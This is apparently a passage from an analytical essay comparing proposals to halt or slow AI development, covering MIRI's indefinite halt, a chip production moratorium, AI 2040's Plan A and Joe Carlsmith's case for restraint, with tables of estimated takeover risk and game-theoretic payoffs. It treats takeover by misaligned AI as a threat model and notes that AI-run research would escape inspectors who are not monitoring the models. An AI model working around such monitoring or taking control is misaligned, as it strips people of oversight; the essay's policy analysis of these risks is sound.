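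If this continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

The usual objection to compute rules is that they leave algorithm research unrestricted, so they become less effective over time. MIRI proposes restricting the research as well. If a ban made algorithms improve ten times more slowly, the four years would become about 42. Nobody has measured how well a ban would work, but several things would help. Few people can do this research, most of them want to keep their jobs and obey the law, and they would lose funding and the right to publish. There is also a precedent from 1975, when biologists voluntarily agreed to rule out some especially dangerous genetic experiments.

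A ban on building more powerful AI has to stop small groups too. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI and would be hard to catch. A single invention can also bring a jump in progress. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress. And inspectors who police a few thousand human researchers will miss research done by AI unless they also monitor what the models are doing.

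The threefold rate may overstate the danger from small sites, since most past gains depended on large-scale training. A halt could therefore last some years longer, but it would still need to restrict research.

### Pausing hardware or pausing software

If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their combined effect grows about tenfold a year. Governments that can stop only one of these trends would still leave growth of about threefold a year, whichever they chose, which is roughly half the original pace on a logarithmic scale.

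Barnett and colleagues describe a chip production moratorium, a hardware pause in which governments would stop the production of new AI chips but leave existing ones alone. Only a few dozen highly advanced factories make such chips, and rival countries could easily confirm for themselves that the factories had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think one country could impose the moratorium on others as a last resort, though shutting down another country's chip factories would carry many of the dangers of MAIM.

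They suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades without any limits on existing chips or on research. This seems optimistic, because if algorithms improved threefold each year, the same chips would be about 59,000 times as useful for training after ten years. The delay could last decades only if algorithms improved much more slowly without new chips to test them on, which is possible but unproven. A moratorium would also be less useful the later it started, because more chips would already exist. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold within two years.

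Plan A instead restricts new algorithms and lets compute grow, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. This creates a compute overhang, which is why Plan A needs MACD and why Forethought leans towards pausing hardware and letting software improve slowly.

With a hardware pause, alignment researchers would get somewhat stronger models to study, and nobody would build up a huge new stock of chips. But each new algorithm would make existing hidden chips more useful, and nobody could withdraw that algorithm if the pause had to become stricter. Companies and hospitals would also have to share a fixed supply of compute.

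Whether to pause hardware or software depends mainly on how a deal is likely to fail. If governments are likely to abandon it openly, pausing hardware is safer, because they will have fewer chips when they start racing again. If cheating is the bigger danger, pausing software is safer, because a hidden project will have less to copy. MIRI's agreement protects against both by restricting algorithms and allowing a cap on chip production, but it gives up the most.

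### If the agreement breaks down

MIRI wants its halt to last as long as alignment requires, potentially for decades. Few agreements are likely to survive that long under this kind of pressure. Plan A gives its own deal a 48 percent chance of failing within ten years. If a halt carried the same risk each decade, it would have a 27 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 14 percent chance of lasting 30. A halt might fail sooner than Plan A's deal because countries give up more, or last longer because a flat prohibition leaves less to argue about.

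Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a warning. It left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Their rule that a departing country must give up its chips would be even harder to enforce against the United States or China, because the remaining members would have to choose between letting it leave and attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as mutual kill switches or data centres in third countries, but these are the main parts of MACD and have the same weaknesses here.

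If a halt collapsed, the world would at least be in a better position than if Plan A collapsed. Because chip production would have been capped and research mostly stopped, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the halt might still take most of a year afterwards. If Plan A collapsed in 2040, the explosion might take hours. But the existing data centres would remain during a halt, so a country could restart quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories would force it to spend perhaps a decade or more rebuilding. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying them because they want people to keep the benefits of today's AI.

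Alignment researchers might also learn less than expected from ten years without stronger AI. If Amodei is right that weak models reveal little about dangerous ones, they could run short of useful things to study. Scher and colleagues would also spend the time on other problems, such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

### What the authors of AI 2040 expect

AI 2040 sets out several paths besides Plan A. They include most of the measures for slowing AI, as well as Plan S, an indefinite halt like the one MIRI proposes. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, estimated how each path would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his figures as Hamamoto reports them. Takeoff means the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over the world. The last column shows the range among five of the authors.

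| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72 percent | 3–15 percent |
| B: sabotage of China's AI | 2–3 years | 50 percent | 8–15 percent |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45 percent | 8–25 percent |
| C: the leader spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40 percent | 10–20 percent |
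| D: race | 1 year | 25 percent | 25–50 percent |
| S: indefinite halt | No estimate | No estimate | Not listed separately |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and he helped write the plan that comes out best. He is more confident that Plan A beats Plans B through D. Even by his figures, domestic regulation, which needs no agreement with China, closes 20 of the 47 percentage points between racing and Plan A.

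Lifland gave no estimates for Plan S, so the comparison is of little help in judging whether a halt would be better than Plan A. The scenario does describe sabotage, even done well, as significantly worse than either, and the likely breakdown of the deal as the main drawback of Plan S.

A halt would also give up much more than Plan A if things went well. In the scenario, Plan A lets AI raise economic output by about 50 percent in 2032 alone, though this figure comes from the authors' own model and they call it uncertain. Many people doubt the whole scenario. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to slow it down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. If he is right, a halt would waste much more money than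 a cap on research.

### Carlsmith's case for brakes

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses the term "capability restraint" for both slowing and stopping the development of more powerful AI. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. One company or country can restrain itself without anyone else's consent. It can use its lead to work on safety, but only until the lead runs out, or it can leave the race, which leaves the danger in the hands of those still racing. Collective restraint can last longer but needs an agreement or a government to enforce it.

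People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence alone faces a 50 percent risk of extinction. The risk is 60 percent if its rival builds it first and 10 percent if both hold back.

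To see how this works, suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world that it leads at 100, a world that its rival leads at 40 and a shared one at 70. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning. The country can then expect these results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

A country in this position should match its rival, whether the rival holds back or rushes to build more powerful AI. An agreement between two such countries would be fairly stable, since neither would gain by breaking it. Inspections would still be useful, because each country has to believe that the other is holding back.

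But with these values, a country that puts its own risk of causing extinction below 37 percent does better by rushing, even if its rival stops. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent risk should be enough to persuade governments to stop. But if rushing carries a 10 percent risk and holding back carries none, a government that cares only about its own outcome will rush unless it values a shared world more than 90 percent as much as a victory. Many governments might not value it that highly. Carlsmith accepts that a government with different beliefs or values may race regardless, and in that case better inspections won't help.

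He is more hopeful about regulation within one country, where a government already exists to enforce it. International restraint worries him more because it could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse their system for tracking chips and researchers. They reply that if things continue as they are, between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

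Carlsmith also points out that the strictest kind of halt can block the alignment research it is meant to make time for. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other work that its technical body considers safe, but how much alignment research this would permit depends on officials who have not been appointed. Carlsmith disagrees with people who want the AI safety community to give up on technical research and campaign almost entirely for restraint.

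He would rather "build the brakes" now, so that governments can stop AI development if stronger evidence shows the need. Scher and colleagues also want governments to prepare in stages, but they warn against delaying the stop itself. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and the number of chips inspectors would have to find keeps growing.
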